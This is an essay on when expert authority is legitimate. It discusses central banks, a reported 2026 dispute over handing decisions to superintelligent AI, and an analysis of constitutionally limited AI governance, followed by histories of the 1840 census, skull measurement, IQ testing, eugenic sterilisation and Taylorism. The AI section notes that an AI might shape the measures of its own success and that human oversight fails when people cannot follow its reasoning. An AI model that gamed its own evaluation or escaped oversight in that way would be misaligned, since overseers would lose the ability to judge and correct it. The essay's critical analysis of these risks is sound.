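People may accept the authority of experts because the experts taught them to. Bernard Williams proposed the "critical theory principle" for such cases in an essay in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Under this principle, people's acceptance of a justification for power does not support that justification if the power itself produced the acceptance.

Suppose a chemical company owns the only newspaper in a town, runs the school and employs most of the parents. Nearly everyone there believes only the company's engineers can judge whether the plant is safe. If 95% of residents told a pollster they were happy to leave safety to the company, then under Williams's principle, we should disregard the poll, though the engineers might still be right about the plant.

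Taken too broadly, the principle would discredit almost every belief, even arithmetic, which most people learn in government-run schools. Williams asks whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. Pupils who found out that the state had chosen their arithmetic lessons would still believe the arithmetic, because they can check it in other ways. The townspeople might well stop trusting the company. But nobody can observe what people would think if they had this understanding, and critics can easily assume that people would agree with them.

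Williams's principle doesn't quite cover a related problem with developers. Most people would probably accept that OpenAI knows more about Astra than anyone outside the company does. This belief seems to be true, and people would keep it if they learned where it came from, so the principle gives no reason to discount it. But OpenAI helps make it true by deciding who may examine Astra.

### Power that people can take back

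The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule by those who know best "guardianship". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, summarises Dahl's objection that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any group could have in practice, and that no identifiable group has ever shown the necessary competence. Dahl also warned against confusing delegation with giving up control. A patient can stop following a doctor's advice and find another doctor, but a people that gave guardians final authority could not dismiss them for ruling badly, because the guardians themselves would judge how well they had ruled.

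Philip Pettit's work gives a reason to object even to guardians who rule well. He defines freedom as the absence of domination, and one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's life as he pleases, even if he never does. The slave of a kind master is still unfree, because his treatment depends on the master staying kind. So in Pettit's view, people need some control over the experts whose decisions they live with, even if those experts decide well.

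Neither argument rules out giving experts a limited job, and there is a strong case for doing so. Central banks are the usual example. A government that controlled interest rates would be tempted to cut them before an election. Suppose everyone expects prices to rise by 2% a year, and the cut raises inflation to 5%. For a while, firms sell more and hire more people. Then workers and lenders come to expect 5% inflation and ask for higher wages and interest, the extra jobs disappear, and inflation stays at 5%. Voters end up worse off than if the government had been unable to change interest rates. They can foresee this, so they have a reason to give the job to a body that does not face election.

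This reason is only partly about knowledge, since a government could hire the same economists and still give in to the temptation.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out conditions for this kind of delegation in *Unelected Power* (2018). The legislature must be able to state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency has met it, and the public's preferences about the goal should be fairly settled. There should be experts outside the agency who can criticise its work. The agency should not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses.

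A bank with a 2% inflation target does well on most of these. Anyone can look up the inflation rate, and plenty of economists outside the bank publish their own forecasts. If inflation runs at 6% for two years, even legislators who can't build an economic model can see that the bank has missed its target, and they can call in the governor to explain. They can also arrange for a new governor or change the law. Rost points out that these checks can make up for one another. A bank that explains its reasoning poorly still has to answer to a committee, and politicians can replace its leaders.

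The bank does less well on gains and losses. If it raises interest rates from 3% to 5%, savers earn more, people with mortgages pay more, and some people lose their jobs. A defender can plausibly say that the legislature accepted such effects when it set the target, as long as the bank sticks to that target. This defence would not be plausible if the bank decided by itself to aim for 4% inflation, or to favour firms whose products it approved of, because someone can know how interest rates work without knowing what the country should want.

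Within those limits, people can get more of what they want from an expert body than from politicians they control directly, and they don't have to study monetary economics. The arrangement also does better on Estlund's test than extra votes for economists would, because a citizen who doubts that central bankers are wise can still accept a law that lets her representatives remove them.

Rost notes that expert bodies tend to expand their mandates beyond what their creators intended, and a formal right to object may not stop them. For example, national parliaments in the European Union can object to a draft law if they think the matter belongs at national level. In 2012 twelve of them objected to a proposal about the right to collective action, which for the first time was enough to force a review. The European Commission did not accept their objection. It withdrew the proposal, but said this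 was because member governments did not support it. The rules would have allowed the Commission to go ahead despite the parliaments' objection.

### If knowing more were enough

The premise that those who know should decide is not limited to humans. If it were true, an AI system that came to know more than people about how to govern would be entitled to govern them. By the same reasoning, a company that claimed the final say over its models because it understood them best would have to give way to any model that understood them better. Someone who wants human experts to rule, but not machines, has to add a condition, such as that people must be able to remove their rulers, and human experts would have to meet that condition too.

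In November 2026 a public dispute broke out over whether people at Anthropic want AI systems to take charge. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that a common view inside the company is that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people). Her unnamed sources said its supporters think it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, to keep humans in charge of curing diseases or preventing disasters after AI has proved better at it. They compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers. Mills also cited an Anthropic slide from several years earlier, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei has often argued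 for human control and that the company trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

The report is weak evidence of how common the view is, because its sources are anonymous and Anthropic's rivals stand to gain from it. Mills quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who wants people to have "the agency over the future", and Alexandr Wang of Meta, who opposes a "handover" of society to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) claims that the "top AI executives" in the story largely represent a position that OpenAI often promotes.

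Amodei answered the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Supporters of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, which he doubts, people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He thinks this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". Like Estlund, Amodei denies that knowing more gives anyone a right to rule, so he does not need to show that the would-be ruler is ignorant. His argument would apply equally to an AI company that claimed a right to rule because of its expertise, and he says he has written against AI labs usurping power.

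Amodei separates governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks there may need to be limits on AI systems that build their successors, and that it may make sense to slow some uses of AI to give people time to adapt to losing jobs. He adds that no single decision-maker should settle such questions. The distinction between governing and automating tasks makes some of the remarks that Mills cites less damaging. In February Amodei had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but an elected government could decide which cases those are.

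It may be hard in practice to let machines perform tasks without also letting them govern. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes one way the first could lead to the second in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that OpenAI published in November 2026 as his own view. If a company does better without human managers, its owners have a reason to step back, and competition gives other companies the same reason. Machines could end up running the economy without anyone deciding that they should. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people in the industry share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. Even if they are right that people will lose control, that does not give anyone a duty to obey whatever takes over.

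Rost considers a more orderly handover, in which a single AI system, far more capable than any human institution, has a limited job under a constitution, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. The system tries to do its job, its mandate expires unless people renew it, and they have the legal power to shut it down. Rost tests the arrangement against six conditions, most of which he takes from what people already expect of bodies like central banks. He concludes that it fails four of them however anyone builds it. Better design might address two of the failures: the system's job would tend to grow, and everything would depend on one machine. The other two, legitimacy and freedom from domination, would in his view require new political theory.

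Legislators can hold a central bank to account because the gap in expertise between them and the bankers is modest. If they could not follow an AI system's reasons, questioning it would tell them little. They might not know whether a bad year was its fault, and so whether to replace it. The checks that make up for one another at a central bank would all fail together with such a system, because each depends on overseers who can judge the work. Raz's test would be hard to apply for a similar reason. People would have to rely on the system's track record, and the system might understand the measures of success well enough to shape them.

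Rost distinguishes reasons that people are not allowed to see from reasons that they could not follow. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, if they were warned about its limits. Judges could not see how COMPAS worked because its developer claimed trade secrecy. Disclosure would have solved that problem, but it would not help with reasoning that no human could understand. The court also let the program inform a sentence but not determine it, which works only if judges can form their own view.

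One might object that Rost gets his result by definition, since he applies conditions that require understanding to an AI system that nobody can understand. He replies that he has not rigged the conditions, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. That is a fair defence of the conditions, but his verdict on AI still depends heavily on the assumption that people could not follow its reasoning. The assumption matters much less where people can check the results, for example by counting crashes per mile driven. Rost suggests that AI authority may have to stay within such areas. He also explains that it might not stay there, because each success gives legislators a reason to hand over another area, and a crisis gives them a reason to do so quickly.

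Estlund's later paper *Epistocratic Paternalism*, drafted in 2019, makes the problem harder. He compares rule by the wise to paternalism and allows that the ban on either is unlikely to be absolute. If one person's competence is low enough, and another would do enough better, the second may be justified in taking charge. This is arguably part of why adults may govern children in ways they may not govern each other. Someone could one day argue that a superintelligent AI system is to adults what adults are to children. A wider gap in ability would strengthen that argument, but it would also make it harder for people to check whether the system was governing them well. Children often can't check their parents' judgement either, but other adults can, and a court can step in when parents fail. No human court could do that for people living under an AI system that knew more than all of them. Another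 AI system might be able to, but people would then have to decide whether to trust it.

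## Race and intelligence science in American law, 1840–1930

David Estlund allows that a wide enough gap in competence might justify one person in taking charge of another. Between 1840 and 1930, Americans several times claimed to have numerical evidence of such gaps between whole groups. In each episode below, someone measured a trait and ranked people by it. Others with public power then used the ranking to defend a law or pass a new one, and the people ranked lowest had little chance to reply.

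### The census of 1840

In 1840 the federal census counted "insane and idiots" for the first time, with separate columns for white and "colored" residents. Marshals and their assistants collected the answers house by house. The physician Edward Jarvis gave the resulting rates in *Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States* (1844). The marshals had reported one in every 144 Black residents of the free states as insane or idiotic, compared with one in 1,558 in the slave states, where the count included free Black people as well as enslaved ones. The white rates were nearly the same in both regions, at one in 995 in the free states and one in 945 in the slave states.

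Defenders of slavery took the 1840 census figures as proof that freedom drove Black people mad. According to Library of Virginia's *Slavery, Madness and the 1840 Census* (2020), a writer in a prominent Richmond magazine argued in June 1843 that general emancipation would eventually prove fatal to the people it freed. The next spring, John C. Calhoun, the secretary of state, whose department ran the census, brought the argument into foreign policy. He wanted to annex Texas, where Britain hoped to see slavery end. In the *Letter from John C. Calhoun to Richard Pakenham* (1844), addressed to the British minister in Washington, he wrote that in every state that had changed the old relation between the races, Black people had sunk into "vice and pauperism", with deafness, blindness, insanity and idiocy "to a degree without example". He concluded that two such different races could not live together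 in nearly equal numbers unless one was subject to the other.

Jarvis at first believed the figures. According to a Washington Post account carried by IBW21, he wrote in 1842, while practising in Louisville, that slavery spared people some of the dangers of "active self-direction". He had noticed that the totals for the insane looked too low, but he assumed that errors in opposite directions would cancel out. He changed his mind within eighteen months.

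Jarvis refuted the figures using little more than the printed census volume, by comparing each town's Black population with the number of Black insane listed there. Scarborough, Maine, had six Black lunatics and no Black residents. In Worcester, Massachusetts, the marshals had entered 133 Black lunatics who were actually the white patients of the state hospital. Massachusetts was listed as having 200 Black lunatics among 8,669 Black residents, or one in 43. Without the Worcester patients, it had 67, or one in 129. A medical journal in Louisville, in a slave state, accepted his refutation within a month. Its reviewer, in *Jarvis on Insanity* (1844), was most astonished by an Ohio township listed with seven Black lunatics and no Black residents.

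Errors like these could not balance out, because so few Black people lived in the North. In the free states, the marshals counted 171,894 Black residents and 9,693 white lunatics. At the white rate, there would have been about 173 Black lunatics, but the marshals reported 1,191. Recording roughly one in ten white lunatics in the wrong column would account for the whole difference. In the slave states, which had 4,900 white lunatics and 2.7 million Black residents, the same share of mistakes would have added only one false case for every 5,500 Black people.

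In the spring of 1844, free Black New Yorkers sent the Senate their own memorial, reprinted as Smith's *Protest Against Racism*. It was written by James McCune Smith, a physician who had taken his degree in Glasgow because American colleges would not admit him. He listed, state by state, the towns with impossible census figures and subtracted 346 false cases from the northern total. That left about one in 200 Black northerners counted as insane, which he thought was still far too high. In Maine, where the marshals had found 94 Black lunatics, an asylum physician put the number at fewer than five. Calhoun had also claimed that enslaved people were thriving, partly because their numbers grew. Smith answered that births measure fertility, and that death rates are a better guide to how people live. Nobody kept death records for enslaved people, but among free Black people in New York and Philadelphia,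 deaths had fallen to 1 in 40 by 1843, from 1 in 21 and 1 in 17 in 1820.

Former president John Quincy Adams, then a member of the House, pressed for a correction, and in December 1844 the American Statistical Association sent Congress a memorial. A committee that included Jarvis had gone back to the handwritten returns in Boston. It found that a deputy marshal had recorded 133 Black lunatics in the household of the Worcester hospital's superintendent on one page and no Black people there on another. The committee found contradictions in other parts of the census too. For example, one town in Maine was listed as having 25 public-school pupils but 1,160 attending at public expense. The committee told Congress that having no census would have been better than having this one, and asked Congress to correct or disown it.

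Calhoun at first denied that the census contained gross errors. When Congress insisted, he hired William Weaver, who had run the census, to investigate it. Weaver had no statistical experience, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Superintendent of the Census William Augustus Weaver*, and he had designed the 80-column form that led the marshals into many of their mistakes. He also held eight people in slavery, as the Library of Virginia notes. Weaver admitted the Worcester error. He explained most of the towns with impossible figures by supposing that the lunatics there were vagrants, and he argued that any other errors were as likely to fall on one side as on the other. Jarvis had made the same assumption in 1842 and given it up. In February 1845 Calhoun told Congress that the census was generally correct, and nobody corrected the figures.

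Congress took more care over the 1850 census and asked Jarvis for advice. *Ratio of Deaths, Insanity, Blindness, Etc* (1853) reported that this census counted one insane person for every 1,338 free Black people and one for every 1,280 white people. Including those classed as idiots, as the 1840 figures did, raises the rates to about one in 570 for free Black people and one in 660 for white people. But people kept using the 1840 figures. *Observations on Insanity, and Its Treatment in Private Practice* noted that critics had found "gross errors" in the 1840 census, but corrected only the one in Massachusetts and still concluded that slavery protected people from madness. As late as 1857, *Black and White Insanity*, published in a medical journal, repeated that one in fourteen free Black people in Maine was insane and attributed this to the struggle for daily bread.

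### Morton's skulls

The census figures were easy to refute because many of them were impossible, but the Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton produced numbers that were mostly sound. Morton collected nearly a thousand human skulls from around the world. He measured the volume of each braincase by filling it with seed, and in later years with lead shot. In 1839 he reported averages of 87 cubic inches for "Caucasians", 80 for Native Americans and 78 for Africans. In 1849, using shot, he reported 92, 79 and 83.

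Morton thought the races had separate origins, and he ranked their minds in much the same order as their skulls. His work soon had political uses. His followers Josiah Nott and George Gliddon write in *Types of Mankind* (1854) that Gliddon supplied Calhoun with Morton's books in 1844, when Calhoun was making his case on Texas. When Morton died, a Charleston medical journal said the South should regard him as its benefactor.

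In 1978 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Morton of unconscious bias. Gould compared Morton's earlier measurements, made with seed, with the later ones made with shot, which he trusted because shot is hard to compress. He calculated that after the switch to shot, the average rose by 5.4 cubic inches for African skulls but by only 1.8 for white skulls. Because carelessness should have affected all the skulls about equally, Gould suspected that Morton had unknowingly packed the seed tightly into white skulls and loosely into black ones. He repeated the charge in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), and Morton became a standard example of how prejudice distorts science.

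Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, remeasured 308 of Morton's 670 skulls. They found that he had clearly mismeasured seven, and that his three largest overestimates were for two skulls he considered African and one Seminole skull, the opposite of what a biased measurer would produce. They concluded that Morton had not manipulated his data and that Gould's own analysis was probably the more biased. But Weisberg and Paul (2016), in *Morton, Gould, and Bias*, point out that Lewis and colleagues checked the published measurements Morton made with shot, which Gould had already accepted, while Gould's charge of bias concerned Morton's earlier measurements with seed.

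Nobody could test that charge directly until Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, reported finding some of the lost seed measurements in Morton's own copy of an 1840 catalogue. For the same skulls, switching to shot raised the African average by 1.9 cubic inches and the Caucasian average by 3.4, so if anything the difference is the opposite of the one Gould described. Gould had compared different sets of skulls, because Morton had borrowed many of those he measured in 1839 and never remeasured them. The evidence now leans against Gould, but only 5 of the 29 African skulls have a known seed measurement, which is too few to rule out what he suspected.

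Whether Morton's measurements were accurate hardly matters for the question of authority. Mitchell compares him with the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann, who independently measured skulls from different races, got similar results, and used them to argue for equality and the abolition of slavery. Tiedemann looked at how much the ranges overlapped, while Morton compared averages. Morton also made no allowance for sex or body size, although larger people tend to have larger heads. Lewis and colleagues, who defend his measurements, think differences in skull size between populations mostly follow climate.

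Even if skull size had been a perfect measure of intelligence, it could not have justified owning less intelligent people. Thomas Jefferson made this point about Black people in an 1809 letter to the French bishop Henri Grégoire, writing that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton understood more than other people, but that this did not make him lord of their persons or property. Jefferson, who doubted that Black people were the equals of white people, did not act on this principle and enslaved several hundred Black people during his life.

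### Mental tests

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence scale in 1905, when the French government wanted a way to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. They arranged short tasks in order of difficulty. In a later version, a child who could do what most eight-year-olds could do had a mental age of eight. Binet did not think the score measured anything permanent, and in 1909 he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of people who believed a child's intelligence could never increase.

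Henry Goddard, who directed research at an institution for the "feeble-minded" in Vineland, New Jersey, brought the scale to the United States in 1908. He believed that feeble-mindedness usually came from a single inherited defect, and he coined the word "moron" for adults with a mental age between eight and twelve. In 1913 he sent assistants to test immigrants arriving at Ellis Island. *Mental Tests and the Immigrant* (1917) reports that 79% to 87% of those tested in each of four groups (Jews, Hungarians, Italians and Russians) scored as feeble-minded. The groups were small, with only 22 Hungarians, for instance, and the assistants had passed over people who seemed obviously normal. Many of the immigrants had just crossed the ocean in steerage, and they answered through interpreters. Goddard himself found the results hard to believe and thought deprivation a likelier cause than heredity,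 but his readers sometimes overlooked these doubts.

Psychologists were able to test many more people during the First World War. In 1917 and 1918, a team under Robert Yerkes examined about 1.7 million American soldiers. Men who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and the others took Beta, which used pictures. Alpha included a question on whether Crisco was a patent medicine, a disinfectant, a toothpaste or a food. On Beta, men had to draw the missing net in a picture of a tennis court. A clever farm worker from Sicily could easily have got both wrong because he might never have come across Crisco or tennis.

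In *The Mismeasure of Man*, Gould describes how examiners worked in crowded rooms where men at the back could barely hear. They explained Beta largely through gestures to men, some of whom had never held a pencil. When the queues for Beta grew too long, some camps sent men who could hardly read to take Alpha, and many of them scored zero. Yerkes's team put the average mental age of white recruits at about 13, and under a loose version of Goddard's definition, nearly half of those recruits counted as "morons".

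The Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham used the Army's test results in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank what he considered the three races of Europe, with the "Nordic" above the "Alpine" and "Mediterranean". In the same results, foreign-born soldiers who had lived in America for less than five years had an average mental age of about 11.3, while those who had been there for more than twenty years averaged about 13.7, close to the figure for men born in the country. An obvious explanation is that people do better on a test about American life, usually in English, the longer they have lived there. Brigham considered this but rejected it, arguing that immigrants had been getting less intelligent because fewer and fewer of them were Nordic.

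The journalist Walter Lippmann had attacked the testers' claims in a series of articles for *The New Republic* in 1922. A popular author had claimed that the average American adult had a mental age of only about 14. Lippmann replied that the average adult cannot be less intelligent than the average adult, and that the claim made as much sense as saying the average mile is three-quarters of a mile long. The scale's adult standard came from tests Lewis Terman of Stanford University had given to a much smaller group, mostly in California, so if 1.7 million soldiers fell below it, the standard was probably wrong.

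Lippmann thought tests could help schools place children, but he objected to the claim that they measured a fixed, inherited quantity, for which he saw no evidence. He also saw that a tester who could prove the claim would hold "a position of power which no intellectual has held since the collapse of theocracy". Terman had written in 1916 that the tests would soon bring tens of thousands of "high-grade defectives" under the surveillance and protection of society. He answered Lippmann mainly with ridicule, comparing him to people who denied evolution or thought the earth was flat. That reply relied on Terman's standing as a scientist and left much of the criticism unanswered.

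Horace Mann Bond, a young Black scholar, analyzed the same Army figures in *What the Army "Intelligence" Tests Measured* (1924). He found that recruits from states with better schools scored higher, and that Black recruits from some northern states had outscored white recruits from some southern ones. If the scores measured inborn intelligence, they would also have implied that white people in Mississippi had little of it.

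Brigham eventually agreed with his critics. In *Intelligence Tests of Immigrant Groups* (1930), he wrote that existing tests could not support comparisons between races or nations, partly because psychologists had been adding together scores for different abilities. He added that his own earlier study "with its entire hypothetical superstructure of racial differences collapses completely". By the time he retracted it, Congress had already cut immigration from the countries he had ranked lowest.

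### Laughlin and Congress

The Immigration Act of 1924 limited yearly immigration from each European country to 2% of the number of its natives living in the United States in 1890. Most immigrants from southern and eastern Europe had come after 1890, so the choice of year greatly reduced their quotas. Italy's quota fell from about 42,000 people a year to under 4,000.

Historians disagree about how much intelligence tests influenced the Immigration Act of 1924. Leon Kamin argued in *The Science and Politics of I.Q.* (1974) that they mattered a good deal, and Gould agreed. In *Intelligence Tests and the Immigration Act of 1924* (1983), Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein found only one mention of the tests in more than 600 pages of floor debate, and it drew criticism. Congress had also restricted immigration in 1917 and 1921, before Brigham published anything on the subject. Steven Gelb,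 Garland Allen and colleagues replied in *Rewriting Mental Testing History* (1986) that a search for test scores misses the wider influence of eugenics, the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children.

Both sides can point to good evidence. Congress would probably have passed a restrictive law without the tests, since many Americans already wanted one for economic, religious and racial reasons. But eugenics clearly played a part, because the House committee on immigration had appointed Harry Laughlin, superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office in Cold Spring Harbor, New York, as its "expert eugenics agent". He counted the inmates of prisons, asylums and other institutions by national origin, compared their numbers with each group's share of the population, and told the committee in 1922 that recent immigrants carried inferior heredity.

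Whether someone is in an institution depends on poverty, age and where their family lives, as well as on any inherited traits. The geneticist Herbert Jennings examined Laughlin's tables in 1923 and found that they did not support the distinction restrictionists wanted to draw between northern and southern Europe. Irish immigrants, for example, ranked poorly. The committee gave Jennings only a few minutes when he came to Washington to testify, although it had let Laughlin testify at length and had supported his research. The committee's chairman, Albert Johnson, was honorary president of a eugenics society.

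### Carrie Buck

Laughlin had more direct influence on sterilisation. He published a model law in 1922, and Virginia drew on it for a 1924 statute that let the heads of state institutions sterilise inmates they judged to have hereditary defects. Officials wanted a test case and chose Carrie Buck, a white eighteen-year-old at the state's colony for "epileptics and feeble-minded" near Lynchburg. Her foster parents had sent her there after she became pregnant. She later said their nephew had raped her. Her mother was already an inmate, and examiners had put the mother's mental age at about eight and Carrie's at about nine.

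Laughlin, who had never met Buck, gave the court a written opinion that her condition was hereditary. The historian Paul Lombardo showed in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (1985) that Laughlin worked from notes supplied by the colony's superintendent, who was seeking permission to sterilise her. Laughlin took his description of her family from the same source, calling them part of the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites of the South". A social worker testified that Buck's baby, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal", but she could not say what it was.

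Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, had served on the colony's board and had supported sterilisation there. He called no witnesses and did not use school records showing that Buck had made normal progress before her foster parents took her out of school. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that a state that may require vaccination may also require sterilisation, and wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The colony sterilised Buck that October. Over the following decades, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under similar laws, about 8,000 of them in Virginia.

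The programme would have done little even if Goddard had been right about heredity. If feeble-mindedness came from a single gene that had to be inherited from both parents, and one person in 100 was affected, then about 18 in 100 would carry one copy and show no sign of it. Those carriers would still have children, so sterilising every affected person in every generation would take about 22 generations to bring the rate down to one in 1,000 and 90 to reach one in 10,000. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett published this calculation in 1917, ten years before Holmes wrote his opinion.

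### From measure to law

None of these measurements could lead to a law unless someone also assumed that the trait was inborn and that having less of it made people unfit to run their own lives. Calhoun, Laughlin and Holmes did little to defend these assumptions, which were easier to pass over when there was a figure to discuss. A reader of Calhoun's letter could spend all his time checking its figures and never ask why a high rate of illness would justify slavery.

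The rankings also made it easier to ignore the people they ranked. In 1851 the southern physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a mental illness, which he called drapetomania. Running away is about the clearest evidence a person can give that he objects to being enslaved, but Cartwright treated it as a symptom. Similarly, once the court accepted that Buck was feeble-minded, it gave no weight to her own opinion about whether she should have children and relied on people who had already decided that she should not.

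### What contemporaries could have tested

People at the time could have applied most of the seven tests without today's science. Jarvis's work on the census was the simplest kind of track-record test, and Bond's work required little more than the Army's own published tables. The eugenicists' predictions took longer to check. Vivian, the baby who had not looked quite normal, was on her school's honour roll in 1931. She died of an illness the next year, aged eight.

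The service test is whether the people who must obey would do better by their own standards. Calhoun claimed something like this for slavery, but many enslaved people risked their lives to reach the free states and hardly anyone chose to go the other way, which is strong evidence against him. To apply the test to Buck, a court would have had to begin by asking what she wanted. Jefferson had already given the main answer on the scope test in 1809. A geneticist might have told Congress how a trait passes from parents to children, but that would not have settled whether the country owed a place to people with it.

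Estlund's acceptability test is a recent theory, but reasonable people were already raising the kind of doubt it requires. He does not count as qualified the view that one's own race should rule, which excludes Calhoun's. Buck's case is less simple because Virginia did not claim to sterilise people by race, but a reasonable person in 1927 could still doubt that a mental age, a few notes and a baby's expression showed what she would pass on to her children.

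The interest test would have rightly raised suspicion about Morton's school. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, applied it to the school in an 1854 lecture. He estimated that ninety-nine in a hundred Americans who believed in separate origins for the races also believed Anglo-Saxons had a right to enslave Africans. Such suspicion is a reason to check a claim, but it does not show that the claim is false. Morton, for example, shared his school's prejudices, but his skull measurements with shot were accurate.

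Outsiders would have had the most trouble with the identification test. Yerkes and Terman both served as president of the American Psychological Association, Brigham taught at Princeton, and Laughlin had earned his doctorate there. In 1920, a careful layperson who looked up their degrees and publications, as Elizabeth Anderson recommends, would probably have trusted them. To learn they were wrong, she would have had to read critics such as Lippmann, who had no training in psychology, or Bond, who was nineteen.

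The means of challenging expert claims failed in different ways. The government printed the census town by town, and Morton published most of his measurements, so critics could check both. But Calhoun, who had the power to correct the census, was relying on its errors. Buck had a hearing, a lawyer and appeals up to the Supreme Court, but none of this helped her because her lawyer agreed with the other side. The colony sterilised her younger sister Doris in 1928 and told her that the operation was for appendicitis. Doris tried for years to have children and didn't learn why she couldn't until she was in her sixties.

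## Scientific management and control of the workplace, 1911–1916

From the early 1880s, the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor and his assistants timed labourers and machinists in Pennsylvania steelworks. He came to believe that every job had one best method, which only careful study could find. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, Taylor (1911) wrote that the science behind almost any manual job is so extensive that the man best suited to the job cannot understand it, because he lacks either the education or the intelligence. He concluded that managers should do the planning and workers should follow instructions on what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Taylor thought the same principles would work in homes, churches, universities and government departments.

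### How the system worked

Taylor was responding to a real problem. At the Midvale Steel Company, where he became a foreman, the machinists had agreed among themselves to work at about a third of the speed he thought reasonable. They had a good reason, which was that working faster could lead their employer to cut the piece rate. Suppose a man earns $2 a day by making 20 parts at 10 cents each. If he speeds up and makes 30, he earns $3, until his employer decides that $3 is too much for a machinist and cuts the rate to 7 cents. He then makes 30 parts for $2.10. Taylor fought the machinists for about three years, firing some and lowering the pay of others. But when friends among them asked whether they ought to work faster, he admitted that in their place he would resist too.

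Taylor decided that the main obstacle was managers' ignorance of how long work should take. He proposed finding ten or fifteen men who were especially good at a job, preferably at different firms, and breaking down what each did into small movements. An observer timed the movements with a stopwatch, dropped the useless ones and combined the quickest of the rest into a standard method. Managers then chose a "first-class man", someone suited to the job and willing to work hard at it, and set him a daily task that such a man could supposedly keep up for years. If he completed it, he earned 30% to 100% more than the usual wage.

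Taylor sometimes paid this bonus through a "differential" piece rate. For a task of ten parts, for example, a firm might pay 35 cents a part to a man who finished all ten and 25 cents a part to a man who finished fewer. A man who finished nine would earn $2.25 instead of $3.50, losing more than a third of his pay.

The claim that workers cannot grasp the science of their own jobs is hard to reconcile with the timing method, which starts by copying what good workers already do. Taylor thought the Midvale machinists together had ten times his knowledge and skill. The observer's contribution was to compare different workers' methods. A man who has worked in only one foundry may never find out that someone in another has a quicker method, but he could probably understand it if somebody showed him.

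### Schmidt and the pig iron

Taylor's favourite example came from the Bethlehem Steel Company, where labourers were loading pig iron onto railway cars in 1899. Each man picked up a 92-pound bar, carried it up a plank and dropped it in the car. The men loaded an average of 12.5 tons each per day and earned $1.15. Taylor says his team worked out that a first-class man should load 47 or 48 tons a day, studied the 75 men in the gang, and picked a labourer he calls Schmidt. A man with a watch told Schmidt when to lift and rest, and by half past five Schmidt had loaded 47.5 tons. Taylor says Schmidt kept this up for three years and earned $1.85 a day.

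Schmidt's output rose by 280% and his pay by 61%. At the old labour cost of 9.2 cents a ton, the extra 35 tons would have cost the company $3.22. Schmidt received 70 cents of that, about 22%, and the company saved the other $2.52, less what it spent on planning and on the man who timed him.

Taylor knew that this looked unfair. He answered that consumers would eventually get most of the gain through cheaper iron, that men like Schmidt were easy to find, and that Schmidt had not invented the method. He also claimed to have shown by experiment that many labourers became shiftless and dissipated if their pay rose by much more than 60%, and concluded that "it does not do for most men to get rich too fast".

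Taylor went beyond judging the work and judged the workers too. He compared the ideal pig-iron handler to an ox and said such a man was too stupid to know what "percentage" meant. Yet he also reported that Schmidt, one of the handlers, had bought a plot of land on wages of $1.15 a day and was building a house on it before and after work.

### What the company records show

Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni found the report that Taylor's assistants, James Gillespie and Hartley Wolle, wrote about the loading in June 1899. The report, which they described in *Taylor's Pig-Tale* (1974), contradicts much of the story. Snow's *How Middle Management Made the Modern World* follows the same events almost day by day.

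On 13 March 1899, Gillespie and Wolle had ten fast workers load iron as quickly as they could. Over a full day, that pace would have come to 75 tons a man. Nobody could have kept it up, so Gillespie and Wolle took off 40% for rest, which left 45 tons. They had no particular reason to choose 40%. A 30% allowance would have made the task 52.5 tons and a 50% allowance 37.5, and they could not tell from a short race which of these a man could manage every day for years. The choice also depended on how much risk of exhaustion was acceptable, and the labourers had no say in it.

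Taylor's book gives a more impressive basis for the task. He describes three rounds of experiments on fatigue, the first with two strong labourers who earned double wages and knew he would fire them if they slacked. The first two rounds produced no law, but after the third his mathematician, Carl Barth, plotted the results and concluded that a man handling 92-pound bars could be under load for only about 42% of the day. Even if Barth was right, most of the other 58% was not rest in the ordinary sense. By Taylor's figures, Schmidt made 1,156 trips of 36 feet in a ten-hour day, one every 31 seconds. Walking back empty-handed would have taken about 250 of the 348 minutes he spent free from load, leaving roughly an hour and a half for everything else, including sitting down.

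Taylor also says he persuaded the men one at a time and without a quarrel. In fact, Hungarian labourers refused to work by the ton on 16 March, and their foreman let them go on working by the day. Taylor's assistants came back the next day with orders to fire anyone who refused, and the men they fired then urged other loaders not to cooperate. Seven men from other groups eventually agreed to start on 30 March, but only five turned up, and three came back the day after. Only Henry Noll lasted. He became "Schmidt" in the book and was at times the only man in the piecework gang.

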